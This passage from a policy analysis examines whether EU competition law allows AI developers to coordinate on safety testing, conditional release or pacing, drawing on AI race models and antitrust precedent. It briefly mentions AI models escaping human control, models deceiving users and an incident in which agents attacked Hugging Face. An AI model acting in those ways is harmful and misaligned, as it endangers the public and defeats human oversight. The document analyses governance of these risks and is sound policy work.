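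The testing standard passes easily, because developers would still compete on price, capability and everything else. The conditional release agreement less clearly passes. Developers would still compete on price, speed and the products they build around their models, and on capability up to the agreed level. But in the Commission's washing machine example, producers give up their oldest models and keep competing to invent better ones, whereas AI developers would hold back their newest models. If customers such as security companies regarded models above the agreed level as a separate product with no real substitute, competition for that product would stop completely until a developer's safeguards passed.

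The Commission allows competition to disappear for a limited time if this has no effect on how competition develops afterwards. A two-week delay before launch would probably qualify, but a six-month delay could change the market permanently, because a developer four months ahead might find that all its rivals had caught up by the time it could launch. It would have lost the reward for its research, and everyone would know that the same could happen again. Letting each developer launch as soon as its own safeguards pass reduces this problem, since the leader can start work on its safeguards earlier.

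The pacing agreement seems to pass the sustainability chapter's test, because developers could still undercut one another and price is an important parameter. The Commission's 2004 guidelines on Article 101(3) are stricter. Under them, an agreement fails if it eliminates competition in one of its most important expressions, in particular on price or on innovation and the development of new products. The Commission relies on these guidelines throughout the sustainability chapter and has not withdrawn them. The two texts are compatible if competition on "one important parameter" is enough only when the competition eliminated is on a lesser one.

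On that reading, the result depends on what the developers cap. If they cap compute, they would still compete to find better training methods, so some innovation would survive. A cap on capability would leave them competing to offer equally capable models at a lower price, which helps customers but isn't the kind of competition that has driven the industry. An authority would probably find that a capability cap fails this condition, even if the developers managed to prove all the others.

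The effect on newcomers also matters. Huijts thinks carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be lawful if they do not impede market entry or expansion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that he compared this to "moat digging", meaning putting up barriers against smaller providers. A compute cap expressed as a growth rate would create such a barrier. If no developer may more than double its largest training run in a year, one with a tenth of the leader's compute needs more than three years to reach the leader's present size, and the leader will have grown in the meantime.

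Competition from outsiders would help an agreement meet this condition, but those outsiders would also take up what the signatories forgo. A pacing agreement with many strong rivals outside it would preserve competition but achieve little safety, while one without them would achieve more safety but preserve too little competition.

### Government encouragement and compulsion

Developers would still have to meet these conditions if the authorities only encouraged their agreement, because Article 101 would still apply. In Section 9.5, the European Commission confirms this for sustainability agreements, including those that public authorities helped to conclude. It says companies escape liability only if the authorities compelled them to make the agreement or reinforced its effects.

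Even a national law that compels companies to cooperate gives them only partial protection from the EU's competition rules. The Commission cites *CIF* (2003), a case about Italian match manufacturers whom Italian law had placed in a consortium that divided production among its members. The Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to break the EU's rules. The authority may not punish companies for past conduct that the law required, but it may punish them if they continue after its decision becomes final. A member state could therefore not give developers lasting protection by ordering them to slow down together.

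The exception for agreements whose effects an authority has reinforced is harder to rely on. The Commission cites two judgments for it, on lawyers' fees and on certification companies in Italy. Both concern when a state breaks EU law by supporting a cartel, and neither establishes that the cartel's members escape liability. A developer could quote the guidelines to the Commission, but a customer suing in a national court could argue that the case law does not support the exception.

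Permission from a foreign government is an even weaker defence. Some of the American exporters in *Wood Pulp* belonged to an association that a US statute of 1918 exempted from antitrust law. The Court of Justice found no conflict with EU law, because the statute allowed export cartels without requiring anyone to form one. The waiver that Amodei has requested would likewise permit cooperation without requiring it.

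The White House accord of 29 September 2026 belongs near the bottom of this scale. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary document, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable. It only encourages the companies to act, so it would not be a defence for an unlawful agreement among its signatories.

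They may not need one for what the accord contains. A company that appoints an auditor and sets up a committee changes its internal conduct and does little to restrict competition. The risk would come from anything the companies added. If they also used meetings under the accord to agree on when each would release its next model, the President's signature would not protect them from the Commission.

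Mondaq reports that in September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Her statement does not change Article 101, but the Commission would find it politically awkward to fine companies that had accepted her invitation. National authorities and private claimants would not face that difficulty.

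Official encouragement can at least reduce a fine. The Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines list it as a mitigating circumstance, and the Commission had already taken it into account in a French case. In 2001, when mad cow disease had frightened consumers away from beef, French farmers and slaughterhouses agreed to set minimum prices and temporarily stop imports. The agriculture minister had pressed them to reach a deal. The Commission still fined their federations about €17 million in 2003, but it reduced the fines partly because of the minister's intervention.

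Only a binding rule would remove the problem, and for companies that sell across Europe it would have to be an EU rule. If EU law barred developers from releasing models above a stated capability level until their safeguards passed testing, each developer would have to comply whatever its rivals did. Article 101 would not apply to that compliance, and by the Commission's reasoning an agreement to do the same thing would no longer be necessary.

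## Whether rivalry or cooperation produces more safety

Companies that say they must cooperate because whoever moves first would lose out are assuming that competition would produce too little of a benefit such as sustainability or safety. Economists have tested this assumption for green products and found that cooperation can leave customers with less of the benefit. Economists who model AI races mostly find that cooperation leads to more safety. The two groups disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether customers pay for the benefit.

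### Two developers

Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to invest in safety or skip it. The table gives one developer's profit in invented units, and the other faces the same choice.

| Choice | Customers ignore safety, rival invests | Customers ignore safety, rival skips | Customers reward safety, rival invests | Customers reward safety, rival skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 8 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
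| Skip | 11 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

When customers ignore safety, a developer always earns more by skipping safety investment, because it saves money and launches sooner. It earns 11 instead of 8 if its rival invests, and 6 instead of 3 if its rival skips too. Both developers therefore skip and earn 6 each. They would earn 8 each if both invested, because an accident that ruined the whole industry would be less likely. An agreement could get both to invest, but each could still earn 11 by secretly breaking it, so they would have to check on each other.

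When customers reward safety, each developer earns more by investing in it, whatever the other does (8 instead of 5, or 9 instead of 6). Both therefore invest out of self-interest and need no agreement.

To turn the first case into the second, customers would have to add more than 3 to the profit of a developer that invests. Legal liability can have the same effect. If a developer that skipped safety expected to pay damages of 4, skipping would earn 7 or 2, and both developers would invest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition does not always reduce safety.

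An agreement can even reduce the kind of safety that customers reward. Suppose investing in safety is expensive, and each developer earns only 5.5 when both do it. Investing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, but each would earn 6 if they agreed not to invest. The carmakers in *Car Emissions* had a similar reason to cooperate.

### When customers pay for the benefit

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, study such agreements in a model of two companies that sell similar but not identical products. The companies decide in two stages:

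1. Each chooses how sustainable its product is. Customers pay more for a more sustainable product, but each further improvement costs the company more than the last.
2. Each sees what the other chose and decides how much to sell. The main results also hold if the companies set prices instead, provided that improvements are expensive enough.

The price that the first company can charge is:

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γ × q₂

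Here a measures how much customers want the product, v₁ is its sustainability, and q₁ and q₂ are the quantities the two companies sell. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how readily customers switch between the products. Reaching a sustainability level of v costs a company r × v² ÷ 2.

Schinkel and Spiegel compare what happens when the companies compete at both stages, agree at one, or agree at both. The table shows the results of their formulas for an invented case in which γ is 0.5, r is 2 and a exceeds the cost of making one unit by 100.

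| What the companies do | Sustainability | Sales per company | Benefit to customers (competition = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on both | 27.1 | 50.8 | 100 |
| Agree on sustainability only | 19.0 | 47.6 | 88 |
| Agree on sales only | 33.3 | 44.4 | 76 |
| Agree on both | 20.0 | 40.0 | 62 |

Schinkel and Spiegel prove that, in their model, sustainability is always lowest when companies agree on it and then compete on sales. A company that improves its product wins customers, some of them from its rival. A company deciding alone ignores the rival's loss, but companies deciding together count that loss as their own, so they have less reason to improve their products. In the invented case, agreeing on sustainability lets the companies halve their spending on it and raises their profits by about 3%.

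Agreements to limit sales have the opposite effect on sustainability, because companies that cannot freely expand their sales compete harder to improve their products. Customers usually lose, since the companies sell less and charge more. Customers gain only if they readily switch between products and the improvements are cheap to make. *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* extends the model to improvements that also change production costs, and finds that the sales agreements that help customers are not profitable for the companies.

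If an authority required that an agreement on sustainability leave customers no worse off, the companies would have to return to the level of sustainability they would have chosen as competitors, and the agreement would achieve nothing. Schinkel and Spiegel conclude that coordinating on sustainability is "generally a poor idea".

This is less damaging to the European Commission's approach than it seems, because the companies in the model agree on an exact level of sustainability, whereas the soft safe harbour requires a minimum that each participant can exceed. If the companies in the invented case agreed on a minimum of 19, each would still have a reason to go higher, and competition would take them back to 27.1, so the agreement would neither help nor harm the environment. A minimum above 27.1 would help the environment, but it would also reduce their joint profits, so they would not choose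 one.

The result can also reverse if one company's improvements help its rival, for example by improving the whole industry's reputation. Schinkel and Spiegel find that agreeing on sustainability then beats competition if this spillover is large enough. When γ is 0.5, the increase in what customers will pay for the rival's product must be more than a quarter of the increase for the company's own. AI developers may be in this position with conspicuous accidents, because a disaster at one company could frighten customers away from all of them. Within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a joint institute to evaluate their plants.

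The model is least useful when customers pay nothing for the benefit. Its companies care about sustainability only because customers do, and it leaves out people who do not buy the product. Schinkel and Spiegel say that including those people would further weaken the case for sustainability agreements, because such agreements produce the least sustainability. But if customers paid nothing for sustainability, companies would invest nothing in it whether they competed or agreed, so the model could not show which produces more.

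### The argument over green exemptions

Schinkel and Leonard Treuren make the broader case against green exemptions in *Green Antitrust*. They argue that companies have stronger incentives to produce sustainably when they compete, even if they care about sustainability for its own sake. In their view, authorities should not relax the competition rules to accommodate the rare genuine agreement. An article on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, makes the same critique. It argues that there is little or no basis in economics for the claim that restricting competition encourages green initiatives, and warns of "cartel greenwashing".

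Schinkel also opposes counting benefits to people who do not buy the product. He argues in slides on the website of CEPR (2022), a network of economists, that counting them lowers the level of sustainability an authority can demand in return for a given price rise. For example, the conditional release agreement in the earlier calculation cost customers €500 million a year and gave them 60% of the benefit. It would have to produce total benefits of about €833 million to compensate them fully. If the authority counted everyone's benefits, €500 million would be enough, so developers could impose the same cost on customers for 40% less safety.

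Supporters of green agreements reply that market prices leave out much of the harm, which puts suppliers and consumers who go green alone at a disadvantage (Dolmans 2021, *Sustainability Agreements and Antitrust*). Holmes argues in *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law* that competition law need not stand in the way of urgent cooperation on the climate. But he accepts in *Competition Policy* (2024) that competition has both good and bad effects on the move to a greener economy.

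Dolmans identifies a gap in the Schinkel and Spiegel model, which assumes that customers are willing to pay, but he still needs a reason for companies to provide the missing benefit once they are allowed to cooperate. If the harm falls only on outsiders, companies that agree to produce more cleanly just raise their own costs, unless they care about the outsiders or can use the agreement to charge more. AI developers differ from most polluters because a catastrophe could destroy their own businesses too. They would therefore have a selfish reason to keep one another safe, but not to count most of the harm to everyone else.

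### Races that risk a shared catastrophe

The best-known model of this situation is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, each with a given level of skill, and each chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. Suppose one team has a skill of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while another has a skill of 0.6 and chooses 0.2. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less skilled and less careful team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues find that adding more teams can increase the danger.

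Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies compete, they spend more on speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because their rivals would expose them to catastrophe anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, reports that limiting companies' resources can backfire when few companies are competing, because companies with more resources can also spend more on safety. A pacing agreement that capped compute for a few leading developers could backfire for the same reason.

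Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on a race between three developers. An early finisher has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard, the running total from which he calculates the probability of catastrophe, before a racing developer accepts it. The answer is:

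N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures (3, 0.0025, 0.075 and 0.5), a developer deciding alone would delay a month only if that reduced the hazard by at least about 0.083. Developers deciding together would need a reduction of only 0.0025, because they would count the whole hazard instead of a third each and nobody would gain a head start.

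| What the three developers do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace that is best for the three together, and the others respond | 57% |
| All race but raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% | 54% |
| All follow a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 47% |
| All slow to the pace that is best for the three together | 6% |

Gan's model supports the claim that developers need to act together, since one developer's restraint achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single company, because in their model rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment. The developers in Gan's model also respond, but they cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

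His table also suggests that extra safety work helps less than one might hope, because developers who feel safer race faster. The model probably exaggerates this effect, since customers in it bring in no revenue and developers therefore lose nothing by diverting compute from them to speed up research.

The probabilities are assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chooses κ so that the developers race at the speed he assumes. He also tries a risk of 25%, which a common rule reduces to 3.8%. If the risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the race he assumes, and the surveys of AI researchers he cites give medians of 5% to 10%. He points out that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

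For the exception in Article 101(3), the more serious limit is that Gan's model leaves out both the benefits to customers and the harm to the public, so its best pace is the one that is best for the developers. The model can therefore help to show that an agreement is necessary for safety, but not that customers receive a fair share of the benefits.

Developers may sometimes slow down without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster affecting both companies becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, both companies race and would not gain from slowing down together. If it is high, racing cannot last, because a company does better to hold back for a while even if its rival does not. At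 intermediate risk, both would prefer a slower pace, but they will still race if each expects the other to.

The boundaries between these ranges are disaster rates of (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed, α is how quickly a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how quickly that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

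An agreement is therefore useful to these companies only in the middle range of risk, where each needs assurance that the other will slow down. Competition law could treat even that assurance as coordination. Joint safety research is much easier to defend, and it also helps because faster safety progress lets the companies sustain a slower pace at lower levels of risk.

The models conflict on whether companies should know more about one another. Armstrong and his colleagues find that better information about rivals' capabilities increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes a slower pace harder to sustain, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices, and they suggest that embedded evaluators could help. The results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they learn.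 Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic, since AI developers release new systems every few months.

### Evidence from behaviour

Experiments offer some evidence of how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development always pays more in the current round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned.

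In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also reacted to what their opponent had just done. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. This supports the idea that rivalry can reduce safety, but the participants were volunteers in a game, while companies have boards, customers and regulators. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* describes, the company that takes the risk also bears the loss, so the game does not test a shared catastrophe.

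Real developers' conduct is harder to interpret. Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos and OpenAI's pause in training show that developers sometimes hold back on their own, but not how much more careful they would have been without competition. Better evidence would come from comparing how long a developer tests its models when a rival is about to launch and when none is. Total safety spending could be misleading, because a company might spend more on product reliability while cutting its work on catastrophic risks.

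### Which safety customers pay for

Customers reward safety when they would suffer without it and can tell which developer provides it. These two conditions give a rough way to sort safety work.

| Harm the work prevents | Who would suffer | Whether customers pay to prevent it | Case for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deletes files or makes costly mistakes | The customer | Yes | Weak |
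| A model leaks confidential data | The customer and the people in the data | Yes, if they can compare developers | Weak |
| Criminals use a model for fraud | Mostly strangers | A little, to protect their reputation | Moderate, though liability might work as well |
| A model helps to cause a pandemic or escapes human control | Everyone, including developers | Hardly | Strongest |

In the first two rows, the main danger is that developers will agree not to outdo one another, so the view of Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, that competition reduces AI risk is well founded there. In the last row, the race models are a better guide.

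Some work belongs in more than one row. Making a model harder to trick protects a bank's data and also makes it harder for an attacker to get instructions for making a pathogen. Competing developers will fund this work as far as the bank needs it. An agreement could add work that matters only against the attacker, such as testing whether an expert in biology can get past the safeguards.

This suggests that the testing standard should concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave reliability to competition. A common minimum for reliability would do little harm, but developers would struggle to show that they needed one. The conditional release agreement fits the last row if its safeguards protect the public from misuse, but badly if they mainly protect paying customers.

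Customers pay for more capable models, so competition supplies capability well. The pacing agreement would suppress capability to obtain a kind of safety that competition supplies badly. Schinkel (2023) proposes that authorities ask whether the benefits of a green agreement are "cartel-specific", meaning that companies could not achieve them by competing. Under this test, developers who wanted to slow down together would have to show that they could not achieve the safety they hoped to gain by competing.

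## Whether the EU should write guidance on AI safety cooperation, and in what form

Each company's lawyers have to guess which AI safety agreements competition law allows. The Commission could reduce the guesswork by publishing its view in advance, as it did for sustainability agreements. Developers, officials and lawyers disagree about whether it should, and those in favour do not all want the same form of guidance.

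### Who wants what

Anthropic's requests have grown. In 2024 it asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination existing antitrust law permits (Felstead). In September 2026 Amodei asked for government mediation or waivers. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Many people support guidance but oppose an exemption, because guidance explains the law and an exemption changes it.

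OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping one another on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The comparison supports sharing safety information, as airlines do with data on accidents and near misses, but not agreements on output, since airlines do not agree on how many planes to fly.

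Felstead wants the US government to combine guidance with legislation modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research. The forms of cooperation he lists as useful even include an agreement to pause development if a model breaches a safety threshold.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined EU law in a 2021 article, before the sustainability chapter existed. They considered forms of cooperation that AI researchers had proposed, including the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence. They found tensions with competition law, but thought companies could reduce many of them by designing their cooperation carefully.

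Huijts, writing after Amodei's essay, distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He sees a risk under Article 101 where developers restrict innovation or put newcomers at a disadvantage. By that distinction, the testing standard is probably acceptable and the pacing agreement is not. The conditional release agreement may or may not be acceptable.

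Ribera's scepticism matters most, because her department would draft any EU guidance. On 17 September 2026 she told a conference in New York that competition mitigates AI risk, according to *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026). In an extract that the European Commission published, she says that digital markets need rules set in advance because enforcement has sometimes come too late. She also says that she wants to stop large technology companies from using their existing dominance to win in AI. In March she told a conference in Berlin that parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs. These remarks do not rule out guidance on safety cooperation, but they suggest that she would leave legislators to decide how much AI progress to give up for safety.

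The day before Ribera's speech in New York, von der Leyen backed the call to slow down and promised to invite the leading developers to discuss it. She also said that Europe would work with partners such as Canada and the UK on model evaluation, verification and AI security, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Developers therefore have an invitation from the Commission's president and a warning from the commissioner whose department investigates cartels, and the Commission would have to settle on one position to publish guidance.

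Most American officials who have spoken on the subject oppose an exemption. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying there is no AI exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, says companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law already allows genuine collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the division, also thinks existing law is sufficient, but has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

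Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts whom the Chamber, a business lobby, chose and did not name. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. The panel's views therefore don't show what the profession thinks, but some of its arguments are good.

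If genuine safety cooperation is already lawful, as Kanter and Woodward believe, an authority loses little by saying so in writing. The main risk is that it might set the limit in the wrong place before seeing any real plans, and companies would then cooperate right up to that limit.

### Whether uncertainty deters lawful cooperation

Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action can deter companies even if their fear is unfounded. This is more plausible for safety work than for ordinary business deals, because a company keeps little of the benefit when it makes the public safer.

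Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion is considering a shared testing programme that would save it €5 million but could bring a fine of up to €4 billion. If its lawyers put the chance of the maximum fine at 1%, the expected cost is €40 million and the developer stays out, however much the public would gain. If guidance reduced the chance to 0.1%, the expected cost would be €4 million and the developer would join. A joint venture worth €500 million to the developer would go ahead at either probability.

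The best argument against writing guidance is that developers already cooperate. Two projects in 2025 went ahead without needing a waiver from competition law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise.

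But both projects left every company free to decide what to release and when. Felstead also notes that the forum has published very little about how its members share information, so outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers made the arrangement narrower than it should be. Existing practice shows only that the law does not deter the mildest cooperation. Guidance would be most useful for somewhat more ambitious plans that are probably lawful, such as binding tests. Stating plainly that a joint cap on compute is not lawful would also save companies time.

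### Whether the existing chapters are enough

The Horizontal Guidelines already cover research, information exchange and technical standards, whatever the purpose of the cooperation. Miller similarly thinks that existing routes in the United States leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Developers can do much of what they want without a new chapter, such as jointly publishing research, reporting known weaknesses and agreeing on a format for incident reports. Difficulties arise when the largest developers do these things together or make promises to one another.

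The block exemption for research agreements, for example, covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign. Two small developers could use it to study how models deceive their users, but the three or four leading developers would probably exceed the limit. The leaders would then have to assess their project individually, although their models are the ones most worth studying.

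The chapter on technical standards offers little reassurance about binding tests. The chapter on information exchange makes it risky to share results for unreleased models, which is where developers find new dangers.

The Commission could close part of this gap by confirming in a single sentence that preventing the systemic risks described in the AI Act is a sustainability objective. The testing standard could then use the soft safe harbour, although its drafters would still have to interpret the conditions on access and quality. This would be an easy first step, and the Commission could take it in a reply to one company.

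No developer has publicly requested such a reply, and sceptics can fairly ask why. An authority learns more from one real plan than from general complaints about uncertainty. However, the Commission has promised replies only for sustainability agreements, so a developer would first have to argue that its plan was one.

### Whether guidance would favour the largest developers

Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the leading AI companies, according to PYMNTS. Guidance could have the same effect to a lesser degree if those companies wrote the standards it protected.

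One of the Chamber's contributors points out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In one American case, a private fire safety association considered in 1980 whether its code should allow plastic pipes to protect electrical wiring. Many local governments adopted the code as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law.

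The steel makers did raise a safety concern, about toxic fumes from burning plastic, but they won by packing the meeting, which the association's openness had made possible. An AI standard set by a vote of all participants would be open to the same abuse, so guidance would need more than a rule that anyone may take part. It could require an independent body to choose the tests and exempt small developers whose models are below the dangerous level of capability.

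Leaving the law unclear does not protect small developers either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already working together on safety, and all three can afford specialist lawyers. A start-up that wanted to join them would have a stronger claim if the Commission had said that such talks must be open to other developers.

Another of the Chamber's contributors objects that agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh competition against safety, and that other social and economic aims would soon follow. This objection is stronger in the United States, because of the ruling in *Professional Engineers*, than in the EU, where Article 101(3) requires authorities to compare an agreement's benefits with its restrictions of competition. But the objection is also right in the EU for the pacing agreement, because Article 101(3) gives officials no way to decide how much capability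 to give up for an unknown reduction in risk.

### What the Commission did in the pandemic

The Commission has issued guidance quickly when it thought lives were at stake. In spring 2020, hospitals were running short of medicines for severe Covid-19. On 8 April, four weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, the Commission published a temporary framework on cooperation between competitors.

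It explained that companies could give certain tasks to a trade association, an independent adviser or a public body. This intermediary could collect figures on production and stocks, work out where shortages were likely and ask each company separately whether it could fill the gap. The companies would see only combined figures.

The Commission went further for manufacturers that needed to coordinate who produced what. It accepted that this would normally be problematic, but said it would not make such cases an enforcement priority if the cooperation was:

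1. designed to increase output in the most efficient way and objectively necessary for that purpose;
2. temporary;
3. limited to what was strictly necessary to address or avoid the shortage.

Companies had to document what they exchanged and agreed, and show it to the Commission on request.

On the same day, the Commission sent a "comfort letter", a written assurance about a particular project, to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers that wanted to coordinate the supply of hospital medicines. The Commission required, among other things, that any manufacturer be able to join, that the companies keep minutes of their meetings and that they exchange confidential information only where it was indispensable. It sent one more such letter, on vaccine production, in March 2021 and withdrew the framework in October 2022.

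The framework is most useful for AI as a model for sharing information after an incident. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. Other developers needed to know at once how the agents had communicated and what weaknesses they had used, in case their own agents could do the same. An independent body could collect such reports, remove commercial plans and warn everyone. The Commission could publish conditions for this in advance, so that companies would not have to seek legal advice during an attack.

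The drug makers' case does not support a slowdown in AI development. The drug makers cooperated to supply more, and the Commission made higher output its first condition, whereas developers who hold back models supply less. Hospitals could also tell when the shortage was over by counting the medicines they lacked, but there is no comparable way to tell when AI has stopped being dangerous.

A short, specific halt is a harder case. Suppose an incident reveals a fault in software that all the leading developers use to isolate their agents. They agree not to run agents with it until someone fixes the fault, which takes ten days, and each company resumes as soon as it has installed the fix. The halt reduces output slightly, but it is temporary and ends with a technical event that every company can check. The Commission could reasonably give a comfort letter for such an agreement. An agreement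 to pause until AI was safe in general would have no end point that companies could check in this way.

### Six possible instruments

The Commission and the EU's legislators could act in several ways, and the fastest give companies the least protection. Most of the timelines below are estimates based on past cases.

| Instrument | Likely time | Legal certainty | Whom it binds | What it could cover |
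|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines | Two years or more | Moderate | The Commission | General rules for all three agreements |
| Stand-alone notice | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise one to two years | Moderate | The Commission | Incident reports and the testing standard |
| Informal guidance letter | About seven months, on the evidence of the port case | Limited to the facts described | No court or national authority | One company's or group's plan |
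| Finding that Article 101 does not apply | Unknown, because the Commission has never made one | High for the agreement concerned | The Commission, national authorities and national courts | One testing standard |
| Block exemption | Two years or more | High for agreements that meet its conditions | All authorities and courts | The testing standard, after some experience |
| EU legislation | Three years or more | Highest | Everyone to whom it applies | Conditional release and pacing |

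A new chapter would have the widest scope, but the Commission revises such texts slowly. It published the final version of the current guidelines 15 months after the draft. Its new guidelines on dominant companies followed a three-year consultation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition*, and replaced guidance from 2008. One of the Chamber's contributors prefers guidance to an exemption because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. The EU's record suggests that agencies can do this but often wait many years, so guidance on AI should have an expiry date.

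A stand-alone notice would avoid reopening the rest of the guidelines. The Commission took this route to let self-employed people who work alone, such as couriers for delivery platforms, bargain collectively without forming an illegal cartel. It began the process in June 2020 and adopted guidelines in September 2022. They describe agreements that fall outside Article 101 and others that the Commission will not act against. A notice on AI safety could use the same two categories.

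An informal guidance letter is less work to write, but it covers only the facts that the applicants describe, and they must describe them correctly. If the Commission later changed its mind, it would normally not fine companies that had relied on its letter in good faith, but customers could still sue those companies.

A finding that Article 101 does not apply would give much more protection. Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to make such a finding on its own initiative if the EU's public interest requires it. The grounds can be that an agreement does not restrict competition or that it meets the four conditions of the exception. National courts may not contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement. Companies could not get such a finding from national authorities, because the Court of Justice held in *Tele2 Polska* (2011), a case about the parallel ban on abuse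 of dominance, that those authorities cannot declare that there has been no breach.

The regulation reserves these findings for exceptional cases, such as new types of agreement that existing case law does not settle. An agreement on a common test for catastrophic AI risks seems a good candidate. The Commission would have to publish a summary of the case and give outsiders at least a month to comment, so small developers could object before it decides.

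The European Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003 and has consulted businesses and lawyers on its options. Legislators could use the revision to let companies request a finding and to set a deadline for the Commission's answer. They would have to limit this to a few important cases, because the old system of notifying agreements left the Commission with more requests than it could handle.

A block exemption would protect every agreement that met its conditions, without the parties having to request it. The Commission may already have the power to issue one, because a Council regulation from 1971 allows it to exempt agreements on research, specialisation and "the application of standards or types". It has used this power for research and specialisation but not for standards. The Commission can exempt a class of agreements only if it can assume with sufficient certainty that they meet the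 four conditions, and it has not yet reviewed any AI safety standards. The power would also be hard to apply to a compute cap, which is not a standard in the ordinary sense.

The farming exemption looks like the most generous model, but it rests on Article 42 of the Treaty, which lets the European Parliament and the Council decide how far competition rules apply to agriculture. The Treaty has no equivalent article for AI. Under Article 103, the Council can adopt rules that define how Article 101 applies in particular industries, but these rules must give effect to Article 101's principles and could not simply permit an agreement that fails the four conditions.

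Legislators could avoid the problem by imposing release conditions or a speed limit on each developer directly. This would take longest. The AI Act, for example, entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it. But legislation would also bind developers who refused to join an agreement, and elected politicians would decide how much progress to give up.

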